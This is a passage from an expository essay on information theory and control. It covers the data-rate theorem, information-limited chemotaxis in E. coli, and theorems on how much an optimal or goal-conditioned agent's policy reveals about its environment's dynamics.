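To make this exact, he imagined giving a system a randomly chosen goal. The bits of optimisation are the most that someone could learn about the goal by looking only at the outcome. Suppose somebody secretly tells the cleaner from the earlier example whether to leave the office lamp on or off. If she can't tell whether it is already on, pressing the switch is as likely to be wrong as right, and someone who sees only the lamp's final state learns nothing about her instructions. If she can tell, she can always follow the instructions, so that person can work out what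 they were. One bit of observation therefore gives her one bit of optimisation, which the conjecture allows.

But the conjecture is false, and Wentworth found a counterexample with the help of people who replied to him. In it, a system can send a million-bit message only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. A system that doesn't know the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, because it will almost never guess correctly. Learning even a single bit can let a system send hundreds more. Suppose a system sends a 1,000-bit number, and a hidden bit decides whether only even or only odd numbers get through. The system can send about 500 bits on average without knowing the hidden bit, and 999 if it knows it.

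Some readers attributed the password's power to the lock. They argued that a password controls a million bits only because somebody built a system that way, and that its user has to know what it opens. That is a fair point about where the power comes from, but it doesn't save the conjecture, because knowing what a password opens is information about the dynamics, and the conjecture counts only what the system observes about the state.

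The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the theorem's baseline includes cases where a blind policy happens to succeed. If entering the right password erased a million random bits, a blind policy that always entered the same password would erase them all whenever that password was right, so the baseline would already be a million bits.

The conjecture does hold for one natural measure of optimisation. *Measuring Optimization Power* scores an outcome by the probability that a random selection would do at least as well, converted to bits by taking the logarithm. If we fix a target and measure the chance of hitting it on the same logarithmic scale, an observation with 2ⁿ possible values can add at most n bits. This is because a blind system could guess at random which value it would have seen and act on that guess. The guess would be right with probability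 1/2ⁿ, so the blind system's chance of hitting the target is at least 1/2ⁿ of the sighted system's. For a system whose goal is to deliver one particular message, the 50-bit password raises the chance of success from 1/2⁵⁰ to 1, a gain of exactly 50 bits.

Even this depends on counting the possible observations rather than the average information. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ equally likely passwords, and a thief overhears the right one one time in a hundred and otherwise guesses at random. By the formula for equally likely states, with N = 2⁵⁰ and p = 0.01, his guess carries only about 0.42 bits of information about the password on average. But his chance of opening the lock rises from 1/2⁵⁰ to about 1/100, a gain of about 43 bits.

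## How much information is needed to hold an outcome over time?

The bounds so far cover a single action, but most systems have to maintain an outcome for a long time. If the environment tends to drift away from the target, old information soon becomes useless, so the controller needs a steady supply of new information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which the controller must receive it.

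### The data-rate theorem

Suppose a chemist wants to hold a tank at 80 °C. The reaction inside gives off heat and runs faster when it is warmer, so any deviation from 80 °C triples every minute if nobody corrects it. Once a minute, a thermometer sends a message to a controller, which heats or cools the tank. If the deviation is x degrees now, a minute later it is

x′ = 3x + u + w,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a random disturbance of up to half a degree either way.

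Say the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a range L degrees wide. Without a message, the range a minute later is 3L wide, plus 1 degree for the disturbance. Heating or cooling moves the whole range up or down, but only a message can make it narrower. A message of R bits has 2^R possible values, so it divides the range into at most 2^R parts, and at least one part is L/2^R wide or wider. In the worst case, the new range is therefore at least

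3L / 2^R + 1

degrees wide. With 1 bit a minute, this is 1.5L + 1, which grows without limit. With 2 bits it is 0.75L + 1, which settles at 4 degrees, and with 3 bits it settles at 1.6 degrees. The range stays bounded only if 2^R is greater than 3, so the controller needs more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits a minute. In general, if deviations grow by a factor a at each step, the condition is

R > log₂ |a|.

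At exactly this rate, the old uncertainty would stay the same, but the disturbances would keep adding to it. Lecture notes from Caltech give a general limit on how tightly a controller can hold the state. For one variable, the range can't stay narrower than W / (1 − 2^(H−R)), where W is the width of the disturbance and H is log₂ |a|. For the tank with 2 bits a minute, this again gives 4 degrees.

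No encoding of the thermometer's readings can get round the limit. If two starting temperatures produce the same ten messages over ten minutes with no disturbance, the controller does the same thing in both cases, and the gap between the temperatures grows by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. So if the temperature can start anywhere in a 4-degree range and must end in a range of the same width, there must be at least 59,049 possible sequences of messages, but ten one-bit messages allow only 1,024.

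### Several variables at once

In most environments, several quantities affect one another. If the system is linear, engineers can describe it by its modes, which are combinations of the quantities that each grow or shrink by their own factor λ (an eigenvalue). The theorem then becomes

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable modes, those with |λᵢ| above 1. If the chemist adds a second tank in which deviations double every minute, the controller needs 1.585 + 1 = 2.585 bits a minute. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems.

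Modes that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum, because the environment corrects deviations without a controller, as when a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The car with cruise control has no unstable modes, since air drag pulls its speed back towards a steady value. Under the theorem, keeping the car's speed within bounds therefore requires no information, although removing the error completely requires integral control.

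Balancing a stick on a fingertip takes information. Stabilising a mode that grows as e^(λt) requires at least λ/ln 2 bits per second. For small tilts, a uniform stick of length l has one mode that grows at the rate λ = √(3g/2l) and one that dies away. For a metre-long stick, λ is about 3.8 per second, so the person needs at least 5.5 bits per second of information about its tilt. For a 25-centimetre stick, λ is twice as large, and the minimum rises to about 11 bits per second.

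Average rates can be misleading if messages sometimes get lost. Suppose the tank's thermometer sends 10 bits a minute, but half of its messages never arrive. The average is then 5 bits a minute, well above 1.585. But each lost message triples the controller's error and multiplies its square by nine. Even if every message that arrived removed the error completely, long runs of lost messages would make the average squared error grow at least 4.5-fold each minute. For noisy links, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure, which requires mistakes about old messages to become rare quickly enough. Each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

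### Control without memory

A system that keeps an unstable environment within bounds must be getting state information at the minimum rate or faster. It doesn't follow that the system stores this information or represents the dynamics. For example, this table can control the tank:

| Deviation now (°C) | Correction (°C) |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | +4.5 |
| −1 to 0 | +1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | −4.5 |

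Each correction cancels three times the midpoint of its row, so any deviation in the table ends up between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees before the disturbance and between −2 and 2 degrees after it. This controller, which has no memory and makes no predictions, keeps the temperature within a 4-degree range for as long as the process runs. No controller can guarantee a narrower range with 2 bits a minute.

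But whoever wrote the table had to know that deviations triple. If they grew 3.5-fold instead, a tank 2 degrees too warm would be 2.5 degrees too warm a minute later, then 4.25, and the temperature would keep rising. Like Maria's card, the table contains information about the dynamics without being a model that the controller consults.

Schemes that work at rates closer to the minimum usually do contain such a model. The thermometer and the controller both keep track of the range in which the temperature must lie, multiply it by the known growth factor, and split it again at the next message. Designers normally assume that they know the dynamics, but *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) treats the case in which the dynamics are known only roughly. If a tank is between 10 and 11 degrees too warm and the growth factor is exactly 3, the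 tank will be between 30 and 33 degrees too warm a minute later without a correction. If the factor is somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5, the range is 25 to 38.5 degrees, so the next message has to remove much more uncertainty. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) studies the case in which the growth factor varies at random without any upper limit, where a finite number of bits can still be enough.

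### How fast can a bacterium climb?

The clearest measurement in a living system of an information rate and the success it allows comes from chemotaxis in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, its movement in response to chemicals. The cell swims fairly straight for about a second (a run), then tumbles and swims off in a new, largely random direction. Receptors on its surface detect attractants, such as the amino acid aspartate. When the concentration is rising, the cell tends to run for longer before it tumbles, so over many runs it drifts towards the source.

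An *E. coli* cell climbing a chemical gradient also needs a continuing supply of information, because each tumble changes its direction and makes what it sensed about the old one out of date. The data-rate theorem doesn't apply, since the cell isn't holding an unstable quantity within bounds. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) derives how fast a cell can climb when it receives information at a given rate.

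A cell's swimming determines how the concentration around it changes, so its movements and those changes share information even if the cell ignores its receptors. The researchers therefore used transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the past signal improves a prediction of the cell's next behaviour when its past behaviour is already known. Transfer entropy is zero for a cell that ignores its receptors.

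Mattingly and colleagues then considered all the ways in which the tumbling rate could depend on past signals, and found the fastest climb for each information rate. This is the same kind of trade-off as relevant information, but measured per second. For shallow gradients, the limit is

v_d / v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · İ / 12D),

where v_d is the climbing speed, v₀ is the swimming speed during a run, and İ is the information rate in bits per second. D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell, and F depends on how it runs and tumbles. F is about 0.53 for a typical cell. With only 0.01 bits per second, a cell could climb at about 6% of its run speed. To determine before each tumble whether the concentration is rising, it would need about 1 bit per second.

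Because the advantage grows with the square root of the information, a small advantage takes very little information. Suppose someone guesses whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. Being right 56% of the time takes about 0.010 bits per guess, and being right 53% of the time takes about 0.0026, so half the advantage over chance takes a quarter of the information. A bacterium can likewise make slow but steady progress with guesses that are barely better than chance.

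### How much information the cells obtain

To find the actual rate, Mattingly and colleagues measured the activity of enzymes called CheA kinases, which respond to the receptors at an early stage of the cell's signalling. Any information that reaches the motors must first pass through these enzymes, so the cell can't use more information than they transmit.

The researchers combined three measurements. They tracked swimming cells to find out what signals a cell encounters. They held other cells in place, so that movement couldn't affect the signal, and recorded how the kinases responded to sudden 10% changes in the concentration of methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate. Finally, they recorded how much kinase activity fluctuated at a constant concentration. Fluorescent labels on two proteins let them follow kinase activity in single cells.

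They found that the kinases obtain (0.22 ± 0.03) g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. In their shallowest gradient, where the concentration rose by about 10% over a millimetre, the rate was 0.0022 bits per second, or one bit every seven and a half minutes. In the steepest, where the concentration rose by about half over a millimetre, the rate was 0.035 bits per second.

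The researchers also found that the cells' climbing speed rose in proportion to the gradient's steepness, from about 0.4 to 1.7 micrometres per second, compared with a run speed of about 22.6 micrometres per second. The climbing speed was 66% of the maximum possible with the information in their kinases, give or take 5 percentage points.

We can also use the bound to infer information from success. Because the maximum speed grows with the square root of the information rate, a cell climbing at 66% of the maximum needs at least 0.66² ≈ 44% of the information in its kinases. Someone who knew how the cells swim and saw only their speed in the steepest gradient could therefore conclude that they obtain at least 0.015 bits per second. The measured rate was 0.035. A rate below 0.015 would have meant that the model or the measurements were wrong, so this was a test of both, but it doesn't confirm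 every assumption. The bound comes from a simplified model of swimming in shallow gradients, and a cell could stay below the maximum speed even if the model were somewhat inaccurate.

### How much information is available

A cell that uses its information well may still receive very little information about its surroundings. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense concentrations about as accurately as physics allows. Accuracy is limited because molecules reach the receptors at random. At an aspartate concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules arrive every second. If a cell swims 20 micrometres straight up a gradient where the concentration rises about 5% per millimetre, the average increases by only about 120 molecules per second, while chance typically changes the count in any one second by about 350.

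In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much an ideal cell could learn from these molecule arrivals about how the concentration is changing. In shallow gradients, a typical real cell's kinases contained at most about 1.4% of that information. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, mainly because the ideal cell's information levelled off. Most of the loss comes from random fluctuations in the cell's own signalling. The study appeared in *Nature Physics* in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

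By the square-root rule, a cell with 1.4% of the available information climbs at about 12% of the speed of an ideal cell that swims in the same way. The group's simulations agreed well with this rule. They also showed that Berg and Purcell were wrong to assume that a cell must judge its direction reliably on every run, which would require a signal-to-noise ratio above 5.3. The simulated cells still climbed when the ratio was 0.15, because small advantages accumulated over many runs.

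In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) objects that a cell can use little of the available information without performing badly. In his model, noise lengthens some runs and shortens others. These effects cancel on average, so the cell drifts up the gradient about as fast as it would without noise. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* instead compares concentrations across its body and picks a direction, so noise sends it the wrong way. In a commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), he adds that the argument that the bacteria perform badly relies mainly on information theory rather than independent simulations of the cell's machinery.

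These positions are largely compatible, because a cell can be robust to noise and still climb a gradient much more slowly than an ideal cell would. Endres asks how noise affects a cell that responds to gradients with a fixed strength, while Mattingly and colleagues ask how fast a cell could climb if it made the best use of better information.

The same level of success can also be achieved with different information rates. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) finds that performance depends on the geometric mean of the information flows from environment to behaviour and from behaviour to environment. Flows of 1 and 4 units would therefore give the same performance as two flows of 2 units. Experiments with bacteria showed a similar range of strategies. We can use a cell's speed to work out the minimum amount of information it takes in, but not the exact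 amount.

The cell also takes in only a very limited kind of information. Its kinases take about ten seconds to adapt to a new concentration, which gives it a short memory and lets it compare the present with the recent past. But as Endres notes, it doesn't explicitly estimate the direction of the gradient, and nothing in the measurements suggests that it predicts where a run will lead. The rule of running for longer when the concentration rises evolved by natural selection, and the cells in the 2021 experiments followed this rule up gradients of methyl-aspartate, even though they can't use it as food.

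## How much does an optimal policy reveal about how the world works?

The walker's best policy, always carrying the umbrella, is blind, but someone who learns that it is the best still learns something about umbrellas. Harwood and colleagues proved exactly how much of this dynamics information an optimal policy carries for a wide class of goals. In an environment with n states and m actions, the amount is

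n log₂ m bits.

For the walker, with two states (dry coat, wet coat) and two actions (carry, leave), it is 2 bits.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process. The agent sees the state and looks up its action in a fixed table with one entry per state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Its goal is a reward for each state, and the only condition is that the rewards aren't all equal. The agent may be maximising its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its total over an unlimited future in which later rewards count for less, or its long-run average. The answer is the same in each case. (If only one step counts, every state must be a possible starting point, because otherwise some entries in the table would never matter.)

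Harwood and colleagues consider an observer who knows the reward but nothing about the dynamics. They represent her ignorance by a uniform prior, under which all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. She then learns which policy is optimal.

In the walker's case, the observer doesn't know four numbers, the chances of a dry coat next hour for each combination of current coat state and action. With only two states, the best action is always the one more likely to lead to the better state. Learning that always carrying is best therefore rules out half of the possibilities for when the coat is dry and half of those for when it is wet. That leaves a quarter of the possible dynamics, so the observer has gained 2 bits of information.

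She does have to know that the policy is optimal, since a rule picked by coin toss, like Tom's, would tell her nothing.

### Why each policy is best equally often

With more states, the best action in one state depends on what happens in the others, so the possible environments no longer split up as simply. The proof shows that the policies still divide them into equal shares.

The proof first has to deal with ties, where two policies earn the same reward. The difference between any two policies' rewards is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, a very smooth kind of function. With discounted rewards, for example, it is a ratio of polynomials. A real analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. So finding one environment where the two policies earn different rewards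 is enough to show that they tie only on a set of environments with no volume.

To construct such an environment, suppose a coat can be dry, damp or soaked, dry is best, and the two policies take different actions when the coat is damp. Let the first policy's action always dry a damp coat, and let every other action, in every state, lead to each of the three states with equal probability. In the long run, the coat is then dry half the time under the first policy and a third of the time under the other. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so the environments in which any two policies tie have zero total volume, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.

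To show that the shares are equal, Harwood and colleagues swap the labels on actions. In the walker's original dynamics, a dry coat stays dry with probability 0.90 if she carries the umbrella and 0.50 if she leaves it. Suppose we swap these two numbers and keep the wet coat's numbers the same. Before the swap, always carrying the umbrella kept the coat dry in about 82% of hours. Now, carrying it only when the coat is wet gives exactly the same result. Every other policy also has a counterpart that performs equally well after the swap, so the best policy in the old environment corresponds to the best policy in the new one.

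The same exchange works for any two policies in any environment if we swap their actions in every state where they differ. It turns each environment where one policy is best into an environment where the other is best, and doing it twice restores the original. It doesn't change volumes, because it only rearranges a list of numbers. So each policy is best in a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments, and learning which policy is best gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

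There is a shorter way to get from equal shares to the number of bits. Write E for the dynamics and Π for the optimal policy. Then

I(E;Π) = H(Π) − H(Π|E).

Once we know the dynamics, we can calculate the optimal policy, so H(Π|E) is zero. The information the policy gives about the dynamics is therefore the policy's entropy, which is log₂ mⁿ bits if all mⁿ policies are equally likely. Calculating it this way also avoids using the entropy of a continuous quantity, which depends on the units.

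### Three bits and twelve numbers

The coat example has three states (dry, damp and soaked) and two actions. The observer can distinguish 2³ = 8 policies, so she learns 3 bits from the optimal one. The dynamics consist of six rows, one for each pair of state and action. Each row has three probabilities, two of which determine the third, so a complete description takes 12 real numbers.

Specifying 12 real numbers exactly takes infinitely many bits. Even narrowing each row to 1% of its possible range takes 6 × log₂ 100 ≈ 40 bits. The gap widens quickly in larger environments. With 1,000 states and four actions, the optimal policy carries 2,000 bits, but the dynamics consist of almost four million numbers.

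The 3 bits don't depend on how detailed the goal is. The walker might give each hour one point for a dry coat, half a point for a damp one and none for a soaked one, or she might care only about not getting soaked. Her best policy may differ between these goals, but it carries 3 bits of information either way.

### Is this a minimum world model?

Since the first version of their paper, which appeared in February 2026 as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood and colleagues have described n log m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" necessary for optimality. This is right in one sense. A policy can't contain more information about the dynamics than the evidence used to choose it. So any process that reliably finds the best policy in environments drawn from the uniform prior, whether it is training, evolution or a person's trial and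 error, must take in at least n log₂ m bits about the environment.

But "world model" suggests an ability to predict, and these bits improve the observer's predictions very little. Before she learns that always carrying is best, her best estimate of each of the four chances of a dry coat is ½. Afterwards, it is ⅔ for carrying and ⅓ for leaving, whether the coat is dry or wet now. The true chances for carrying are 0.90 if the coat is dry now and 0.45 if it is wet. The typical error she should expect in each estimate (its standard deviation) falls only from 0.29 to 0.24. She knows which action is better in each state, but not how much better it is or how likely the coat is to get wet.

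Other goals of the same kind may not help. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives an example of two environments that have the same optimal actions for every possible reward over states. With the coat and umbrella standing in for Batra's abstract states and actions, the chances of a dry coat next hour are:

| Coat now | Action | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
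| Dry | Carry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry | Leave | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wet | Carry | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wet | Leave | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In both environments, carrying the umbrella is best for someone who wants a dry coat, and leaving it is best for someone who wants a wet one. Apart from not caring, these are the only goals that can be expressed as rewards over two states. A person could therefore choose perfectly for any of these goals and still be badly wrong about what happens when someone goes out in a wet coat without an umbrella.

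Richer rewards reveal more. If the observer knows the best actions for every reward that depends on both the state and the action, Batra's theorem typically still leaves two of the four numbers free. If rewards can also depend on the next state, the best actions determine all four. (Richens and colleagues recover approximate transition probabilities from an agent that achieves many goals of a different kind.)

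A system may also store more than its best actions. Many learning programs keep a numerical value for each action, which is the total discounted reward expected after taking it. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) shows that exact values can reveal where an action leads, if the dynamics are deterministic and no two states have the same value. Suppose an action has a value of 7.3, its immediate reward is 1, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The next state must have a value of (7.3 − 1)/0.9 = 7, and only one state does. A policy records only which action has the largest value, not the values themselves.

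The worst policy carries as many bits as the best, which is more awkward for the "minimum world model" reading. The policy that earns the least reward is the best one for the opposite reward, which is also non-constant, so the same theorem applies. An observer learns as much about umbrellas from a walker who gets as wet as possible as from one who stays dry, provided the observer knows which outcome the walker's policy achieves. If the observer knew only that the policy was either the best or the worst, with equal chances, she would gain 1 bit rather than 2. She could tell whether the same action keeps the coat drier in both states, but not which action keeps it drier in either state.

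The figure of n log₂ m bits is also the most that a table with n entries, each with m possible values, can hold about anything. So the theorem does show that the optimal policy's table is completely full of information about the dynamics, and that changing any entry would make the policy worse. But this means the number measures the size of the table, which, like Block's list of conversations, gives answers without the reasons for them.

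Harwood and colleagues write that their result concerns how much information an internal world model must contain, not what form the model takes. Maria's card and Joan's mental picture of the walk could produce the same table and would then get the same number of bits.

### What the observer believed beforehand

An observer who already knows how umbrellas work learns nothing from the walker's policy, because she could have predicted it. If she is 90% sure that carrying is better in each of the coat's two states, and the two judgments are independent, she learns 2 × 0.469 ≈ 0.94 bits on average. The average information she gains is the entropy of the policy under her prior, which is at most n log₂ m bits for any prior.

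She doesn't need a uniform prior to gain the full amount. Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to any prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions. For example, she may think it rarely rains, so the coat will probably be dry next hour whatever the walker does. As long as she expects this equally from carrying and leaving, all four policies are equally likely to be best, and she still gains 2 bits.

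The condition is stricter than it sounds, because the proof involves swapping actions in some states and not in others. Suppose the observer thinks umbrellas either shed rain or funnel it, with equal chances, and that their effect is the same whether the coat is dry or wet. Swapping "carry" and "leave" in every state wouldn't change her beliefs, but swapping them only when the coat is dry would. She expects the best policy to be either always to carry the umbrella or always to leave it, so learning which one is best gives her 1 bit of information.

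In the real world, the effects of an action in different states are usually related. A door that opens with a push in the morning will almost certainly open with a push in the afternoon. The theorem's uniform prior treats these as unrelated facts and counts both, so n log₂ m can greatly overstate what a well-informed observer would learn.

Rewards that depend on actions break the symmetry in another way. Suppose the walker cares only about the next hour, and carrying an umbrella is half as bad as having a wet coat. Carrying the umbrella is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a dry coat by more than 50 percentage points, which happens in an eighth of the possible dynamics for each state. Under the uniform prior, the observer learns 1.09 bits from her policy on average. But if she always carries the umbrella, the observer learns 6 bits, because this policy is optimal in only one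 environment in 64. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards of this kind to future work.

### Policies that are less than perfect, or that learn

The theorem covers only policies that are optimal, deterministic and memoryless, in environments where the agent sees the whole state. Harwood and colleagues list these limitations and ask whether a near-optimal policy must still carry a minimum amount of information.

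A policy can carry less information about the environment if it doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose the walker always takes the umbrella unless leaving it would raise the chance of a dry coat next hour by more than 20 percentage points. She never gives up more than 20 points, and her policy carries 1.81 bits instead of 2. Researchers who design learning programs deliberately use this kind of reduction. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that aim to learn a simplified version of their environment, which takes fewer bits than identifying the real one.

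Limited observation also lowers the figure. If a walker can't tell whether her coat is dry, her table has only one entry, so her policy contains at most 1 bit, even if it is the best policy available to her.

Memory makes the biggest difference to how much an optimal policy reveals. An agent with memory can try every action many times in every state, record what happens, and then mostly take the actions its records favour, with further trials that become steadily rarer. In almost every environment, its long-run average reward will equal that of the optimal policy, because the trials become too rare to affect the average. Since this rule succeeds nearly everywhere, learning that an agent follows it and performs optimally gives an observer no information about the environment's dynamics. That information is in the agent's records, which it can build only by acting.

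## Can a model of the world be read out of an agent that achieves many goals?

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains a model of its environment. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state. The proof uses goals where the agent has to make the important choice before it has tried anything, so memory doesn't help it.

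### Goals made of smaller goals

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which choose actions based on a given goal and what has happened so far. The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its dynamics never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In the original theorem, the agent also sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

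The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, or to take a particular action there, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such sub-goals has depth n. For some goals, completing any one of several sequences is enough. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can deal with a broken machine either by repairing it step by step or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

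The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible chance. If the best possible agent reaches some goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 reaches it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, but makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

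### Betting on a sticky door

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer wants to learn this probability but can't see the door. She can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first.

She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It must either ring its bell or flash its light, and then push the door five times, returning to the closed door after each push, however long that takes. If it rang the bell, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it flashed the light, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The bell and the light don't affect the door. Any two different actions would do, because they only commit the robot to one alternative.

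After its first action, the robot can't switch to the other alternative or make the door open more or less often. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on whether it rings or flashes:

| k | Chance of success if it rings | Chance of success if it flashes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Flash |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Ring |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Ring |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Ring |
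| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | Ring |

The observer raises k from zero until the robot rings instead of flashing. A perfect robot switches at the median number of openings, which is 1 here, so she estimates the probability as 1/5 = 0.2. This estimate is rough, because a perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.13 and 0.31. With 50 pushes instead of five, it would switch at k = 15, which would give an estimate of 0.30 and narrow the range to between about 0.29 and 0.31.

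She can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time instead of trying every k, so six questions are enough for 50 pushes. She can then do the same for every other combination of state, action and next state.

To choose well, the robot must already have information about how sticky the door is, whether from training, from its designers or from earlier experience. It could find out by pushing the door, but by then it has already rung or flashed. Brooks's advice to sense the world instead of keeping a copy doesn't help, because the robot can see that the door is closed but not how often it will open.

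### How accurate is the estimate?

An agent that makes mistakes may switch at the wrong k. Richens and colleagues proved that each estimate is nevertheless within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

of the true probability P. A goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1, because the first action is one sub-goal and each try adds two: reaching the door and pushing it, and then getting the required result. Five pushes therefore need a depth of 11, and 50 pushes need a depth of 101. If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/9) ≈ 0.22 at depth 11 and √(0.42/90) ≈ 0.07 at depth 101.

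The proof uses the two choices on either side of the switch. When the robot first rings, at some value k, "at most k openings" must be at least 1 − δ times as likely as "more than k". The two chances add up to one, so the chance of at most k openings is at least

(1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

At k − 1 the robot flashed, which meant betting on at least k openings, so the chance of at least k openings must also be at least this large. For δ = 0.1, both chances are at least 0.47, so k must be near the middle of the distribution.

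To make "near" exact, the proof uses a form of Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that a random number is at least t standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the average. Combining this with the previous result gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The number of openings has a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)), so k/N can't differ from P by more than

√( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

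Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

The actual error can be smaller than this bound. For the sticky door, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at exactly the same k as a perfect one, with either five or 50 pushes. With five pushes and k = 1, for example, flashing would be only 89% as likely to succeed as ringing, just below the required 90%. Richens and colleagues show that for nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

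Even a very bad agent reveals a lot if its goals are long enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that the theorem covers agents that usually fail. Suppose the robot's failure rate is 0.9, so it only has to achieve a tenth of the best possible chance of success. With 50 pushes, it must still switch between k = 11 and k = 19, which gives an estimate between 0.22 and 0.38. The robot can choose the worse side when the two sides' chances are fairly close, but not when one side has almost no chance of success.

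The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on fewer than about 1.4% of pushes, a perfect robot would most likely see no openings in 50 pushes, so it would ring at k = 0. The observer would estimate the probability as zero and couldn't tell a door that opens once in a hundred pushes from one that never opens. Richens and colleagues note that agents limited to shorter goals need not have learned about unlikely transitions. This could matter in practice, since a robot that falls down the stairs once in a hundred trips needs to account for that risk.

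### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result for goals of depth 1, which the next state has to satisfy. To find out whether this was only a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues considered agents that do as well as possible on every depth-1 goal but may do very badly on longer ones. They proved that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

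The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's behavior is consistent with any given transition having any probability from 0 to 1.

The agent's choices still give information, but only about which action is better, like the n log₂ m bits in an optimal policy. An observer who sees the walker always carry her umbrella can't rule out that a dry coat stays dry only 1% of the time with it, because the coat might stay dry no more often without it.

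The sticky door goals avoid this problem because they compare two possible results of the same action, the door opening and the door staying shut, rather than the effects of two actions. With a single push, the robot reveals only whether the door opens more than half the time, and each further push allows a finer comparison.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested their idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simpler version of the procedure, in which an agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

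None of the agents met the theorem's conditions. They all failed some goals completely, no matter how long they had trained, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals at an average failure rate of 4%, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the maximum goal length they could handle at that rate.

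Giving the same agents longer goals helped much less. For agents with 10,000 steps of training, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.034 at a depth of 50, but was still 0.031 at a depth of 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155.

This is because the agents' own models were inaccurate. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and used those estimates to choose actions. In 10,000 random steps, an agent takes each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically wrong by about 0.03, so the agents' own models probably account for most of the remaining error. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

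The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices without access to the agent's internals. It doesn't show that agents trained without a model have one, because the researchers had built these agents to learn and use a model.

Doing the same in a realistic environment would also be hard. Even this small one has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues say that larger environments will need better algorithms. Nobody has a complete list of states for a language model that browses the web, so an observer would first have to decide which situations to treat as different. Richens and colleagues suggest starting with agents already trained to follow instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language used to express the goals in the theorem.

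### Random choices, poor eyesight and fewer goals

Many agents, including most built on language models, choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents if their failure rate is below one half.

The limit is one half because the robot could choose between its bell and its light by tossing a coin. It would then succeed half the time, whatever k is. No robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this one always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about the door.

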